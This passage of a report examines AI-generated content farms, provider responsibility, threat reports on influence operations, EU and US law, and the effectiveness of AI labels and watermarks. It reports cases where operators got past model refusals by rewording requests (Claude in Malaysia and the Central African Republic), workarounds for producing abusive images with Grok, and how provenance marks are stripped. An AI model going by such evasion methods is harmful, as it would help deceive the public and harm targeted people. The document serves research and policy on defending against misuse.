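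These filters may not remove the posts that engagement favours. In the Twitter data, popularity was only loosely related to how well a post was written, so a filter for poor writing would let many popular posts through. AI-made text can also be difficult to filter. *SynthSentry* (2026), which proposes a way to detect it in training data, notes that earlier studies of collapse offer no procedure for judging an unlabelled collection. The public also knows little about the exact filters used for current commercial models.

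Some selected AI output has reached public datasets. Besides JourneyDB, Ferbach and colleagues point to LAION-Aesthetics, which includes AI-made images selected by a model of human taste. But enlarging a picture or rating its beauty is a different signal from the likes and watch time that a feed counts. None of these studies traces a change in a released model to viral posts in its training data.

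Such a change would also be hard to trace. OpenAI could explain the goblins because it had the reward scores and the training examples, and because the word is easy to count. If a model with secret training data learned a slight preference for outrage from millions of posts, outsiders would have much less evidence to examine.

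## What are model providers responsible for?

A company that trains a model on engagement helps cause whatever follows from that training. Most providers are less directly involved. They sell or give away a model, and other people choose the prompts, publish the outputs and rank the posts. The case against a provider is strongest when the harm is clear from the request itself, as when someone asks the model to undress a real person. It is weaker when only an account's overall pattern of use looks suspicious, and weakest when a harmless output becomes misleading after a platform spreads it.

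### The argument and its objections

The argument for provider responsibility is that providers supply the means, can foresee the combined result of many outputs, profit from volume, and can sometimes reduce the harm more easily than anyone else.

Providers supply the means, since few content farms could make hundreds of clips a day without a model. But a model has many uses, and most of a farm's outputs may be lawful and harmless. People rarely blame a camera maker for a hoax photograph. That comparison fits a company that gives its model away better than one that runs the model on its own computers. OpenAI, for example, runs its model for every request and can refuse, whereas a camera maker has no part in the pictures its customers take.

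Providers can also foresee that some outputs will mislead people, because farms have worked in public for years, but not which ones, since platforms and audiences decide what spreads. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a prompt that produced seven tweets for a network linked to Russia. Six X accounts each posted one of them. The most popular tweet, from an account with over 600,000 followers, got more than 150,000 views, and the least popular, from an account with 827 followers, got 57. OpenAI concludes that follower counts probably mattered more than the use of AI. Six tweets with different wording can't prove this, but OpenAI couldn't have predicted from the prompt which tweet would do well. Providers can therefore take general precautions, but they have a good excuse for failing to predict a particular hit.

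The premise about profit depends on how the provider charges. At the list prices from the TikTok study, a farm that made 1,000 clips a day would pay between $790 and $2,510 a day. But the provider may not profit from that revenue. Sora seems to have used a huge amount of computing power without earning enough to justify it, according to *Why OpenAI killed Sora* (Field, 2026). Under a flat monthly subscription, a busy farm may cost the provider more than it pays. A provider also usually earns the same from a clip whether ten people or ten million watch it, while a platform's advertising income grows with views. The platform therefore has a stronger financial reason to promote hits than any the provider may have to tolerate high volume.

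The premise about cost comes from the economics of accidents. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the party who can avoid an accident most cheaply should usually bear its cost. When someone asks a model to undress a person in a photograph, the provider is that party because it can refuse before the image exists. Once the image exists, the victim and several platforms may have to search for copies.

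Strict filtering of harmless-looking clips would block many ordinary users. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service makes 10 million clips a day and viewers will mistake 100 of them for news. A filter that catches two-thirds of those and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest would stop 67 misleading clips and about 200,000 harmless ones, or roughly 3,000 harmless clips for each misleading one.

Farms can also switch models. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, but ChatGPT refused. The user later asked it to polish a status report, which suggested the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes a Russian operation that returned after OpenAI exposed it a year earlier. Its operators also tried other companies' tools to make videos for YouTube and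 TikTok. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), people who misuse its models increasingly seem to use several models at once.

Users can switch to another model when one provider refuses a request, which limits what that provider can achieve by refusing but doesn't excuse helping. A shop that knowingly supplies a fraudster can't defend itself by saying that the shop next door would have done the same. Refusing also achieves more if the other models are worse, slower or more expensive.

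### Four kinds of provider

Some providers offer their models through an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the models. The provider sees the prompts and outputs and knows which customer's account they belong to, but it may not know who is using the customer's app. It can cut off the customer, but that also cuts off the app's innocent users.

The change log in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) shows that the company has changed its approach to such customers several times. In February 2021, its rules barred apps that generated tweets or Instagram posts. In November 2022, it stopped requiring developers to register their apps and relied on monitoring instead. Since November 20, 2026, it has required advance approval for services that give other people direct access to its models, but not for apps that only use a model to power their own features.

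A provider with a consumer app, such as ChatGPT, can see more of each user's activity, including earlier requests and abandoned drafts. It can refuse requests, and it can warn, slow down or ban the user. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company may see a deceptive campaign while its operators are building it, but loses sight of it once it goes live. Anthropic then relies on public reporting, its own open-source research and data from other companies to learn what happened.

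A company that owns both the model and the platform can connect a request to the views its output receives. One such company is xAI, which owns X and, according to Gizmodo (2026), renamed itself SpaceXAI in July 2026. It can refuse to make an image or, if it makes one, stop recommending it, warn viewers or delete it. It also has the clearest conflict of interest, because it may gain from the engagement a harmful image attracts.

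Anyone can download an open-weights model and run it on their own computer, so its publisher sees no prompts, cannot ban users and cannot recall copies. The Chinese operation that OpenAI reported ran models such as DeepSeek and Qwen locally. A publisher can choose the training data, test the model before release and set licence terms, but users can ignore the terms and remove safeguards through further training. Almost all of the publisher's responsibility therefore concerns the decision to release. Release also has benefits to weigh, since researchers used open models in several of the training experiments described above.

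### A farm with 1,000 harmless videos a day

Suppose a content farm makes 1,000 short videos a day of storms in fictional towns. Each video is lawful and harmless when the model generates it. Every day, viewers mistake three of them for news of a real disaster, and those three reach millions of people.

The farm bears the most responsibility because it chose realistic disasters, posted them without enough context and can see the confused comments. A provider with a consumer app sees 1,000 ordinary requests a day for storm scenes. Checking each clip for one minute would take its staff nearly 17 hours a day for this farm alone, and they still couldn't tell which three would mislead people.

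The platform has an easier job because selection has already reduced the number of clips to check. If only five of the farm's clips pass 100,000 views, the platform's staff can check them in five minutes. They can also read comments from viewers asking which town is under water. For individual clips, then, the platform can prevent harm with less effort than the provider can, so the fourth premise does not hold for the provider.

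The provider can do more about the account as a whole. It could ask what the clips are for, or refuse to add features such as a broadcaster's logo. A farm could make this harder by making 100 clips on each of ten accounts, or by using several providers. An API supplier might see the farm's requests only as part of the traffic from a popular video app, and a publisher of open weights might never learn that the farm existed. But if one company owned both the model and the platform, it could trace the three clips back to the account on the first day.

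The provider's responsibility grows once it knows about the problem. If the platform tells it that the farm's clips have misled millions of people, the provider no longer has to predict the harm. It would then be knowingly supplying a farm that misleads the public, even though each new request still looked harmless.

### What the providers' rules prohibit

The four main American providers all ban spam, but their rules on deception and fake engagement differ. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has the longest list, and Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is the oldest of the four current texts. xAI publishes its rules as SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026).

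| Provider | Deception | Fake accounts and engagement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bans deceit, fraud, scams and impersonation | Does not name fake engagement |
| Anthropic | Bans misleading information about people, groups and events | Bans fake personas, fake news outlets and networks that hide a common source |
| Google | Bans scams, and bans claiming that only a human made the content in order to deceive | Does not name fake engagement |
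| xAI | Bans misleading others about the use of AI | Bans fake accounts but does not name fake engagement |

Anthropic has separate guidance on agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks for a user. *Using agents according to our usage policy* explicitly bars people from using them for fake engagement, including click farming, artificial likes or comments, and manipulating traffic figures. The other three companies have no explicit rule against this conduct, but they could still prohibit it as spam or deceit.

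It's less clear whether the storm farm breaks these rules. None of the four policies defines spam or sets a maximum number of outputs. Google's rule on human authorship applies only if the user means to deceive, and the farm could argue that it never claimed to have filmed a real storm. Anthropic's ban on misleading information about events does not mention intent, so it might cover the clips. xAI's rule could be the broadest because it also covers users who are "not being transparent" about AI, so the farm might break it just by not disclosing that it used AI.

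Providers also need to enforce their rules. Anthropic may warn users, slow or limit their access, or ban them. It banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), but that total covers every kind of violation, so it doesn't show how many belonged to content farms. Google uses both automated systems and human review, according to the help page for its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*.

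### What the threat reports found

Providers also publish threat reports about people they have caught misusing their models. The most relevant cases are influence operations, in which people try to sway the public while hiding who is behind the message. Anthropic describes nine that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

One of the nine worked much like a content farm. LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency, used Claude to write and rewrite stories for about 70 fake news sites. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, under the names of invented journalists. The prompts specified a fixed format, exact lengths and three or four links to other articles on the same site, partly to help the sites rank well in search engines. The network sometimes rewrote one story in opposite political directions for different audiences. On September 11, 2025,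 its sites published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. More than 250 fake X accounts commented on the network's posts.

In another case, a Turkish company used Claude to build an election platform for use in Malaysia, with about 1,000 fake X accounts. Its dashboard let a user choose how many artificial views a politician's account should receive, and Anthropic saw a request for one million views.

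OpenAI's *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026) describes a group, probably based in China, that studied ranking more directly. Its members posed as Americans and complained about the electricity used by data centres. In a report they uploaded to ChatGPT, they analysed how Facebook's recommendations, groups and advertising could help them reach people. They planned to keep testing topics, formats and audiences, as content farms do to find popular posts. OpenAI does not report how many people their posts reached.

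Both companies grade the reach of operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. Category 1 is activity on a single platform that doesn't spread further, and Category 2 is activity on several platforms without a real audience. Category 3 includes some spread to real communities on several platforms, and Category 4 includes coverage in mainstream media. The table also includes a pro-Russian think tank described in OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) and "Trolling Stone", a campaign that attacked *Rolling Stone* Argentina for its reporting on a Russian guru.

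| Operation | Found by | Reach | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| LKM's fake news sites | Anthropic | Little visible engagement | 2 |
| Malaysian election platform | Anthropic | No evidence of spread to real communities | 2 |
| Pro-Russian think tank | OpenAI | Few views per post, but Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers | Low 3 |
| Russian-linked posts on X and Telegram | OpenAI | From 57 to over 150,000 views for six tweets from one prompt | High 3 |
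| Trolling Stone | OpenAI | Fewer than ten reactions to a typical Facebook post, but articles in regional news outlets | Low 4 |
| Pro-Russian radio in the Central African Republic | Anthropic | Daily FM broadcasts, and stories in local news outlets | 4 |

Other operations did no better on social media. "Uncle Spam" posted on both sides of American political disputes and got little authentic engagement, and OpenAI rated it Category 2. OpenAI rated another operation, which spread false claims about the security of ChatGPT users' data, Category 1.

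AI let these operations produce more content, but the successful ones mostly reached people through existing audiences, such as a radio station's listeners or a large account's followers. This supports the objection that distribution matters more than generation.

However, the sample represents commercial content farms poorly. The companies can report only the operations they catch, and Anthropic describes its cases as notable rather than typical. Some operations had little reach because Anthropic stopped them early, as it did with LKM. A farm can also drop any topic that fails and copy whatever works, while political operators want to spread a particular message. One false-news account in the TikTok study got more than 85 million views, far more than any single post in these reports.

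Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes hostile groups shifting towards "industrial-scale" use of generative models, including for hacking.

### Responsibility for the whole system

In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) argue that acceptable outputs are not enough evidence that a system is safe to use repeatedly. They want providers to report which version and settings they tested, on whom and for how long. A tool for one small task would need less evidence than a chatbot that gives personal advice for years.

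Li and colleagues' position paper mainly discusses chatbots and presents no new data. They do cite a finding that applies to producers on social media. People who received positive feedback for expressing moral outrage became more likely to express it again. They also treat responsibility as shared. Users choose what to do, but platforms shape the choices they see, and a harmful pattern can develop even when both have reasonable goals.

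Basir sets a stricter standard, under which a system is responsible only if no sequence of steps can bring it into an unacceptable state:

Reach(N, M₀) ∩ M_bad = ∅

Here N is a Petri net, a diagram in which places hold tokens and events move them. M₀ is the starting arrangement of tokens, and Reach(N, M₀) is the set of all arrangements that can follow from it. M_bad is the set of unacceptable arrangements, and the formula requires that the two sets do not overlap.

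In the storm farm example, each token represents a realistic clip that the platform is recommending before anyone has checked it. If more than five such clips at once would be unacceptable, the platform's software can prevent this by blocking the recommendation of a sixth until someone has checked one of the five. Merely making each clip less likely to go viral would not meet Basir's standard, because six could still go viral by chance.

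The standard works well for a limit that software can enforce. It's too demanding for most harms from publishing, because a service that lets people post freely can rarely make a bad outcome impossible. It also treats the model, the ranking system, the moderators and the audience as one system, and doesn't specify which company must act. In the storm example, only the platform can enforce the limit. A provider could meet the standard on its own only for outcomes it fully controls, such as whether its model makes a certain kind of image.

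### Who is legally liable?

American law has not settled what model providers are responsible for. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information somebody else provided. It generally protects YouTube if a user uploads a defamatory video. But a service loses this protection for content it helped create or develop, and lawyers disagree about whether a model provider helps create or develop its model's output.

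Opponents of immunity point out that a model writes sentences and draws pictures that the user never supplied. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have said that it doesn't cover generative AI. Defenders reply that the user's prompt determines the content, and that courts have protected search engines when they display extracts from other people's pages.

A possible test comes from a 2008 case against the housing website Roommates.com, in which a federal appeals court asked whether the service had materially contributed to what made the content unlawful. The answer could differ from one output to the next. A user who types a false accusation and asks for a video script about it has supplied the unlawful part, but the model supplies it if it invents the accusation in response to a neutral question.

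A provider without immunity can still win a defamation suit. The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused Walters of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because ChatGPT warned users about errors and the journalist had not believed the claim.

Design claims avoid part of the dispute because they concern how a product works rather than what someone published. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court let parents sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed and allegedly encouraged reckless driving. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies over the suicide of a 14-year-old user. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court never issued a final ruling on whether the design was defective.

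Courts also disagree about ranking. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), one federal appeals court held that TikTok's recommendations were its own speech, so Section 230 did not protect them. Another had held in *Force v. Facebook* (2019) that recommending users' posts was part of publishing them. The Supreme Court left the question open in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023).

None of this would do much for the people the storm farm misled. The clips don't defame anyone, and courts rarely compensate people for believing that a fake flood was real. The law is more useful when an output harms an identifiable person.

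The EU regulates models and platforms under separate laws. The AI Act applies to companies that develop or deploy AI systems. It includes duties to mark AI content and requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The Digital Services Act, under which the Commission is investigating X, covers services that host or distribute users' content. A host isn't liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, but it must act quickly once it learns of it. The largest platforms must also reduce risks, including those from their ranking systems.

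Under this division, the storm farm's provider would answer for the model and the platform for the ranking, but neither law requires the two companies to trace a clip from its prompt to its audience. If a model is built into one of the largest platforms, the company is presumed, under the AI Act's preamble, to meet that Act's corresponding duties by managing its risks under the Digital Services Act, unless new serious risks appear. Grok on X and Grok's separate app can therefore face different rules in the EU, as they do in Britain.

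Victims who want compensation usually need another law. A new EU directive makes software companies liable for defective products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, even if victims can't prove negligence. It covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not being deceived by a video. The European Commission also proposed a separate law on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025.

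### Four duties and the evidence for them

Providers should test features as the public will use them. This duty has strong support where the request itself is harmful. *Grok'd*, by the Centre for Information Resilience, reports that Grok's website still needed no login after X had put image generation behind a paywall. A member of the centre's staff used the site, without showing identification, to edit a childhood photograph of themselves to show them in a bikini. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) covered Grok's mobile app, website and account on X, and rated the overall risk "unacceptable". A company that tests only one of these can miss a failure in the others.

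CIR also notes that ChatGPT and Google's image tool Nano Banana, which have basic safeguards, have been "far less visibly abused at scale". This evidence is weaker because Grok published its images in public threads, where abuse was easier to see. Testing would also help less with the storm farm, because nobody can reliably predict which clips viewers will misread.

Providers should also watch for patterns across an account's requests. LKM's prompts, for example, all demanded the same fixed format. But Anthropic found LKM's account through ongoing investigations into influence operations, and linked the sites to it through their shared hosting. Anthropic's own detection systems did find the account behind the Malaysian platform. CIR also found patterns in a sample of 1,625 requests for Grok to alter pictures of people, from one hour on January 7, 2026. Of these requests, 72% concerned women,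 and more than half used similar or repeated wording that served only to undress or degrade someone. CIR concludes that blocking key phrases could quickly reduce such abuse. However, it used keywords to find the requests, so its sample probably contains more repetition than requests to Grok overall.

CIR recommends extra checks on new accounts that make many sexualised requests. Six of the 20 most active accounts in its data had joined X in 2025. It also argues that paying users are easier to trace and keep out after a ban, although charging for access without other safeguards would just turn abuse into a paid feature. The Malaysian case and CIR's data suggest that monitoring can find abuse, but neither measures how much harm it prevents. Li and colleagues warn that looking for long-term patterns can turn into surveillance. A provider could reduce that risk by counting outputs and repeated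 prompts before anyone reads an account's full history.

A third duty, which has moderate support, is to share signals with platforms. OpenAI began investigating a Russian operation in Africa after a lead from Meta, which banned the Facebook Pages involved. Anthropic published technical details linking LKM's 70 sites to one account so that other companies could act. These cases show that sharing helps companies find operations, but not how much it reduces the operations' reach, and they concern covert politics more than ordinary content farms. For the storm farm, signals from the platform to the provider would be more useful, because the provider can't otherwise know that the clips misled anyone. Both companies would have to limit what they share about innocent users.

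The duty to act on known abuse has the strongest support because it requires no prediction and burdens ordinary users little. On January 4, 2026, X publicly promised to act against illegal content. Five days later, CIR's analysts took 15 minutes to find two workarounds that people were using to make child sexual abuse material with Grok. They also found a way to keep non-consensual adult images from being deleted. A company with access to its own records could have found these at least as easily.

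Refusing a single request often isn't enough to stop abuse. When Claude refused some of the Malaysian platform's requests, the operators negotiated milder wording and kept building towards the same goal. In the Central African Republic, an operator asked Claude to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. After Claude refused, the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. A provider that knows about such abuse needs to monitor the account and ban it if the abuse continues. A publisher of open weights can't monitor or ban users, so it can only make its next model harder to misuse.

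## Do labels and watermarks change what spreads?

A label can change what spreads if viewers react less to posts they know are AI-made, or if the ranking system shows labelled posts to fewer people. Most experiments suggest that labels make viewers react slightly less, but there is little public evidence that labels affect ranking. Either way, the platform first has to identify a post as AI-made, and audits in 2025 and 2026 found that platforms often failed to label AI content.

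### Four ways to mark AI content

The simplest way to label AI-generated content is to ask the person posting it to disclose that AI made it. Gao, Ahmed and colleagues examined the policies of 40 popular platforms in mid-2025 for *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) and found that disclosure was one of the most common measures. This works with honest creators, but someone who has forged a news report has good reason not to say that AI made it.

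Under the C2PA standard, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an AI tool attaches signed metadata to each file it makes, so disclosure does not rely on the creator's honesty. The metadata can include the tool, the author and later edits, and its cryptographic signature shows whether anyone has tampered with it. But anyone can still delete the metadata entirely. A screenshot creates a new file without it, and platforms that don't support the standard may strip it, as Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) explain in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*. A picture without C2PA data could therefore be a real photograph or a screenshot of an AI image.

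A watermark is part of the content. Google's SynthID, for example, slightly changes a picture's pixels in a pattern that Google's software can detect but people can't see. A screenshot copies the pixels, so the watermark usually survives. However, a platform has to check for it with the right software, heavy editing can damage it, and people who run an open-weights model on their own computers may be able to leave it out. Some tools also add a visible mark, such as a small logo in the corner, but viewers can overlook it and producers can crop it out.

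Detection software can check uploaded files that carry no mark. It looks for traces left by the generation process, but it can work poorly on altered files or output from unfamiliar models. It also wrongly flags some human-made posts as AI-generated, and these errors add up when most posts are human-made. YouTube introduced its own detection system in May 2026. Creators can remove the labels it adds, but not labels based on more reliable signals.

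### How the losses add up

Methods that rely on marks can fail when the content is made, posted or displayed:

share labelled = share marked × share of marks that survive × share of surviving marks that platforms display

Suppose tools mark 80% of AI content, half of those marks remain after posting, and platforms show labels for 60% of the content still marked. Then 24% of AI content (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6) has a label. If every tool marked its output, the share would rise to only 30%. Even if each step worked 90% of the time, about 27% of AI content would have no label.

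Platforms may also label deceptive content less often than average. If forgers removed nine in ten of the marks in this example, platforms would label only about 5% of forgeries.

In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) tested part of this chain on September 21, 2026. They asked ten popular AI tools for a realistic picture or video of a person walking down the street. The tools produced 17 files, 15 of which had machine-readable marks. The researchers posted the files on four platforms and checked for labels after 24 hours. The last column of the table comes from 10,722 posts collected separately in late August.

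| Platform | What creators must disclose | Test uploads labelled | Labels visible without opening the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | Realistic video and sound, but not still images | 14 of 17 | 60% |
| TikTok | Realistic scenes or people | 10 of 17 | 100% |
| X | Nothing, though creators can add a label | 7 of 17 | 100% |
| YouTube | Photorealistic content | 5 of 8 | 82% |

The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%. Missing marks explain few of the failures. The two unmarked files, both from a tool called Luma, accounted for seven uploads. Without those uploads, the platforms still labelled only 34 of 52, or 65%. TikTok labelled neither of the OpenAI files, although OpenAI's tools attach C2PA data and TikTok says it reads it. Only the Google Gemini files got a label everywhere.

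The researchers then downloaded the posts where they could. Most of the original marks were gone, so anyone who downloads a labelled video and reposts it elsewhere may remove the evidence by accident. Google's and OpenAI's verification tools could still recognise their own companies' marks. Only TikTok consistently added its own mark to the files it had labelled.

This was an easy test, because the researchers posted the files without trying to hide where they came from. It was also small, with one account and one prompt.

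### How often real posts have labels

The AI Forensics audit of search results in June 2025 also checked for labels. Stanusch and colleagues found that 58% of the AI content in their first TikTok collection, and 41% in the second, ten days later, had neither a label nor a disclosure from the creator, such as a hashtag. Creators had added all but one of the labels on TikTok. On Instagram, only 3 of 13 distinct AI posts had a label. Videos that mixed AI and other pictures were labelled in 17% of cases, compared with 53% of fully AI-made ones.

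In August 2025, the group's follow-up study of AI accounts on TikTok found that TikTok itself had labelled only about 1% of their posts. In 2026, the publication Indicator uploaded content from Google's, Meta's and OpenAI's models to five platforms. According to Rijsbosch and colleagues, YouTube labelled roughly half of it, TikTok about a third and Instagram 14%. Instagram did far better in the September test, perhaps because its detection had improved, but the two tests used different files.

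In the August 2026 collection, platforms applied more of the labels themselves, and creators added only about 40% of those on Instagram and TikTok. But Rijsbosch and colleagues found large gaps where a label would be most useful. They examined 400 posts found with keywords such as "flood", "war" and "trump", and identified 43 deepfakes, which they defined as fabricated or altered images and videos that appear genuine. Only 14 of these, or 33%, had a platform label. With so few cases, the margin of error runs from about 19% to 47%.

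The researchers counted a post as fabricated only if they saw clear signs of it, so they probably missed the best forgeries. The platforms had labelled five posts in which the researchers found no clear signs of AI. Deepfakes in the full sample, which also included posts found with AI-related keywords, had a median of 160,000 views.

### How viewers react to a label

The largest study of labels and engagement, *Made with AI* (Carney, Riveros and Tully, 2024), compared reactions to TikTok posts before and after the platform required creators to disclose AI content. According to Science Says' *"Made with AI" gets lower engagement*, the data covered 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts. Posts that viewers knew were AI-made got 7% to 8% fewer likes and about 7% less engagement overall.

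Other changes on TikTok could distort a before-and-after comparison, so the researchers also ran eight experiments. In the 2026 version of the paper, Carney et al. conclude that a label makes viewers feel less connected to the creator, partly because they think the creator put in less effort. With a label, participants rated the creator's effort 15.6% lower and felt 14.5% less connected. The label did not reduce engagement when participants believed that the AI tool took skill and work to use.

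This explanation makes the result hard to apply to content farms. The study looked at creators whose followers may care about them, and Science Says warns that the effect might not hold for accounts known for AI content. Viewers of a fruit drama probably never felt close to its creator, so a label has less connection to weaken.

Smaller studies disagree about the effect on engagement. Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer's *AI Content Labeling and User Engagement on Social Media* reports that labels reduced engagement in the Copenhagen Business School experiments, in which 325 and 371 participants looked at Instagram profiles. Sørensen reports that the loss was greatest for emotional posts and smaller for posts that AI had only enhanced. But Lau's *This Video Was Made by AI* describes a study of short videos in which disclosure raised engagement, even though viewers thought less of the quality. In the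 June 2025 audit, Stanusch and colleagues found no significant difference in engagement between labelled and unlabelled AI videos on TikTok, but creators had chosen which videos to label.

A label can also reduce trust in accurate content. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, showed 16 news headlines to each of nearly 2,000 Americans. Half of the headlines were true, and ChatGPT had written half. On a scale of 1 to 6, some participants rated each headline's accuracy and others rated how likely they would be to share it. Labelling the AI headlines lowered the ratings by 0.17 on average. Perceived accuracy fell by 0.21. Willingness to share fell by 0.12, a difference that could be due to chance.

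The label had a similar effect on true and false headlines. Headlines written by people also lost between 0.12 and 0.20 when the researchers deliberately mislabelled them as AI-made. Labels like these could therefore move attention from AI content to human content without moving it from false AI content to accurate AI content. A "false" label had more than three times the effect, but somebody has to check a claim before a platform can label it false.

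A second experiment, with about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain, helped explain the distrust. The label had no detectable effect when participants learned that AI had only polished the text or written a first draft. It lowered ratings when they learned that AI had chosen the topic and written everything, and it lowered them about as much when they got no explanation. People seem to assume that "AI-generated" means no human was involved.

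### Whether unlabelled posts look more trustworthy

If a platform labels some AI posts, viewers may assume that everything else is genuine. Researchers found a similar problem with fact-checking and called it the implied truth effect. When some false stories had a warning, people became more likely to believe false stories without one.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues tested AI labels on 1,354 people in the United States and the EU. Each person judged 24 simulated news posts, which combined true or false claims with AI-made or human-made images. One group saw no labels, another saw correct labels on all the AI images, and a third saw some labels on the wrong posts.

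People correctly judged false claims with AI images 84.9% of the time when the images were labelled and 82.1% when they weren't. But the groups that saw labels were more likely to believe false claims beside human-made images, and less likely to believe true claims beside AI images. Overall, labels made people slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. On a measure where 0 means guessing, they scored an average of 0.41 with labels and 0.47 without, a difference that was only just statistically significant. This suggests that people treated the label as evidence of whether the claim was true, although it only describes how the image was made.

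This side effect could make real photographs with false captions, an older kind of deception, more convincing. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) cites another experiment, by Pawelczyk and colleagues, in which labels made nearby unlabelled content seem more authentic.

Altay and Gilardi found no such effect in either of their experiments. In the second, the presence of labels changed ratings of unlabelled headlines by 0.04 points, which is consistent with no effect. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found, in a representative sample of British adults, that labels lowered the perceived accuracy of the labelled text but had limited wider effects. The risk may therefore be greater for images than for text. It also grows as platforms miss more AI content, because more forgeries then appear among posts that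 viewers assume are genuine.

### Whether a label affects ranking

Viewers can't tell from a label whether the ranking system uses it. In the June 2025 audit, labelled AI videos ranked about as high in TikTok's search results as unlabelled ones. But Snapchat has announced that it will stop recommending wholly AI-generated videos in Spotlight, its short-video feed (Hutchinson, 2026, *Can the apps stop AI slop?*). Deezer already does the same with AI music.

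Instagram's reports to the EU show that it sometimes limits the reach of AI content. Between January 2025 and September 2026, 99.97% of its reported decisions about content tagged as "synthetic media" were to remove or demote it. But the EU database has no category for labelling decisions, so the reports can't show what happens to a post that Instagram labels and leaves up.

A label can also affect ranking indirectly, by reducing the reactions the system counts. The cat video in the first section scored 0.0835 under X's 2023 formula. If a label cut its chances of a like, repost and reply by 7% each, the video would score 0.0777 and still rank well above the news analysis, which scored 0.0655. The same cut could matter more to a post that had only just qualified for wider promotion.

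A platform could measure a label's whole effect on spread by hiding it on randomly chosen posts and comparing how far posts spread with and without it. It could also hide the label only from viewers while the ranking system still used it, which would separate the effect of viewers' reactions from the effect of the ranking system.

### Letting users see less AI

Pinterest lets users limit AI content in their feeds, with separate controls for different topics. A slider in TikTok's topic settings lets users ask for more or less AI content. Such controls allow for the fact that some people enjoy this material and others don't. They could also affect ranking more than an on-screen label does, because users are instructing the system to change what it selects.

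There is little evidence on how well these measures work. Hutchinson lists Pinterest's control among the platforms' new measures but gives no figures for its effect. An outside test would need many pairs of new accounts that differed only in this setting, because feeds vary so much between accounts.

A filter can remove only the AI content that the platform recognises. Suppose 60 of every 100 posts in a feed are AI-made and the platform recognises 20 of them. Hiding those 20 leaves 40 AI posts among 80, so half the feed is still AI-made. The remaining AI posts would also be the hardest to recognise.

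Filters also require people to find the setting and use it. Someone who falls for AI-made news may not realise there is anything to filter, so these controls are better for avoiding annoying AI content than for preventing deception.

### What the law requires

The EU's main marking rule, Article 50 of the AI Act, took effect on August 2, 2026. It requires providers of generative AI to put machine-readable marks in their output. Providers whose systems were already on the market had until December 2 to comply. People and companies that use AI to make deepfakes must also disclose this visibly, but the Act exempts individuals acting in a purely personal capacity. A content farm that earns money from its videos would presumably not qualify for that exemption.

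Article 50 does not require platforms to label what their users post. The Digital Services Act lists prominent labels only as one possible way for the largest platforms to reduce risks. A provider could therefore mark a video as the law requires, and a platform could then strip the mark without breaking Article 50.

In their review of the law, Gao and colleagues describe China as the only country that requires labels nationwide on all kinds of AI content in any public online space. The rules apply to both AI providers and the platforms that distribute the content.

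California's AI Transparency Act initially covers large AI providers. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, extends it to large platforms from January 2027. These platforms will have to show users any provenance data the platforms find, and must not knowingly strip it. Under India's rules for online services, as changed in February 2026, large platforms must ask users to declare AI-made content, and must check the declarations and label the content.

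These laws could close some of the gaps the audits found, especially where they bind platforms as well as providers. They will have less effect on people who use unmarked models or remove the marks on purpose. Creators also have a reason not to disclose AI use if doing so lowers their engagement by 7%, unless they risk a larger penalty, such as loss of pay.

### Deception and enjoyment

Provenance information helps most when knowing that AI made the content would change viewers' minds. The fake report of a French coup is a clear example, because the footage was the only evidence for the story. A label would also help viewers of the storm farm's clips, and the platform could add one without guessing which clips people would misread.

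The likely benefit of labels is modest. In the experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, participants wrongly accepted a false claim in about 179 of every 1,000 judgements when the AI image beside it was unlabelled, and in 151 when it was labelled. If a label worked equally well in a real feed, a labelled deepfake with 160,000 views would deceive about 4,500 fewer people than an unlabelled one. If platforms labelled only a third of deepfakes, the average benefit would fall from 28 to about 9 people per 1,000. Real viewers might also pay less attention than participants who knew they were looking for false claims.

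A label that warns of harm may discourage sharing more than one that only mentions AI. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites research by Wittenberg and colleagues in which both kinds of label reduced belief in misleading posts. Labels about AI origin alone barely changed people's intentions to engage with the posts, while warnings about harm were better at discouraging people from sharing misinformation.

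Platforms can also mark real footage. YouTube displays "Captured with a camera" in a video's description if C2PA data confirms it. A news agency could use such data to show that its footage is authentic, even if forgers never mark their fakes. But most genuine videos have no C2PA data, so viewers should not take its absence as a sign of forgery.

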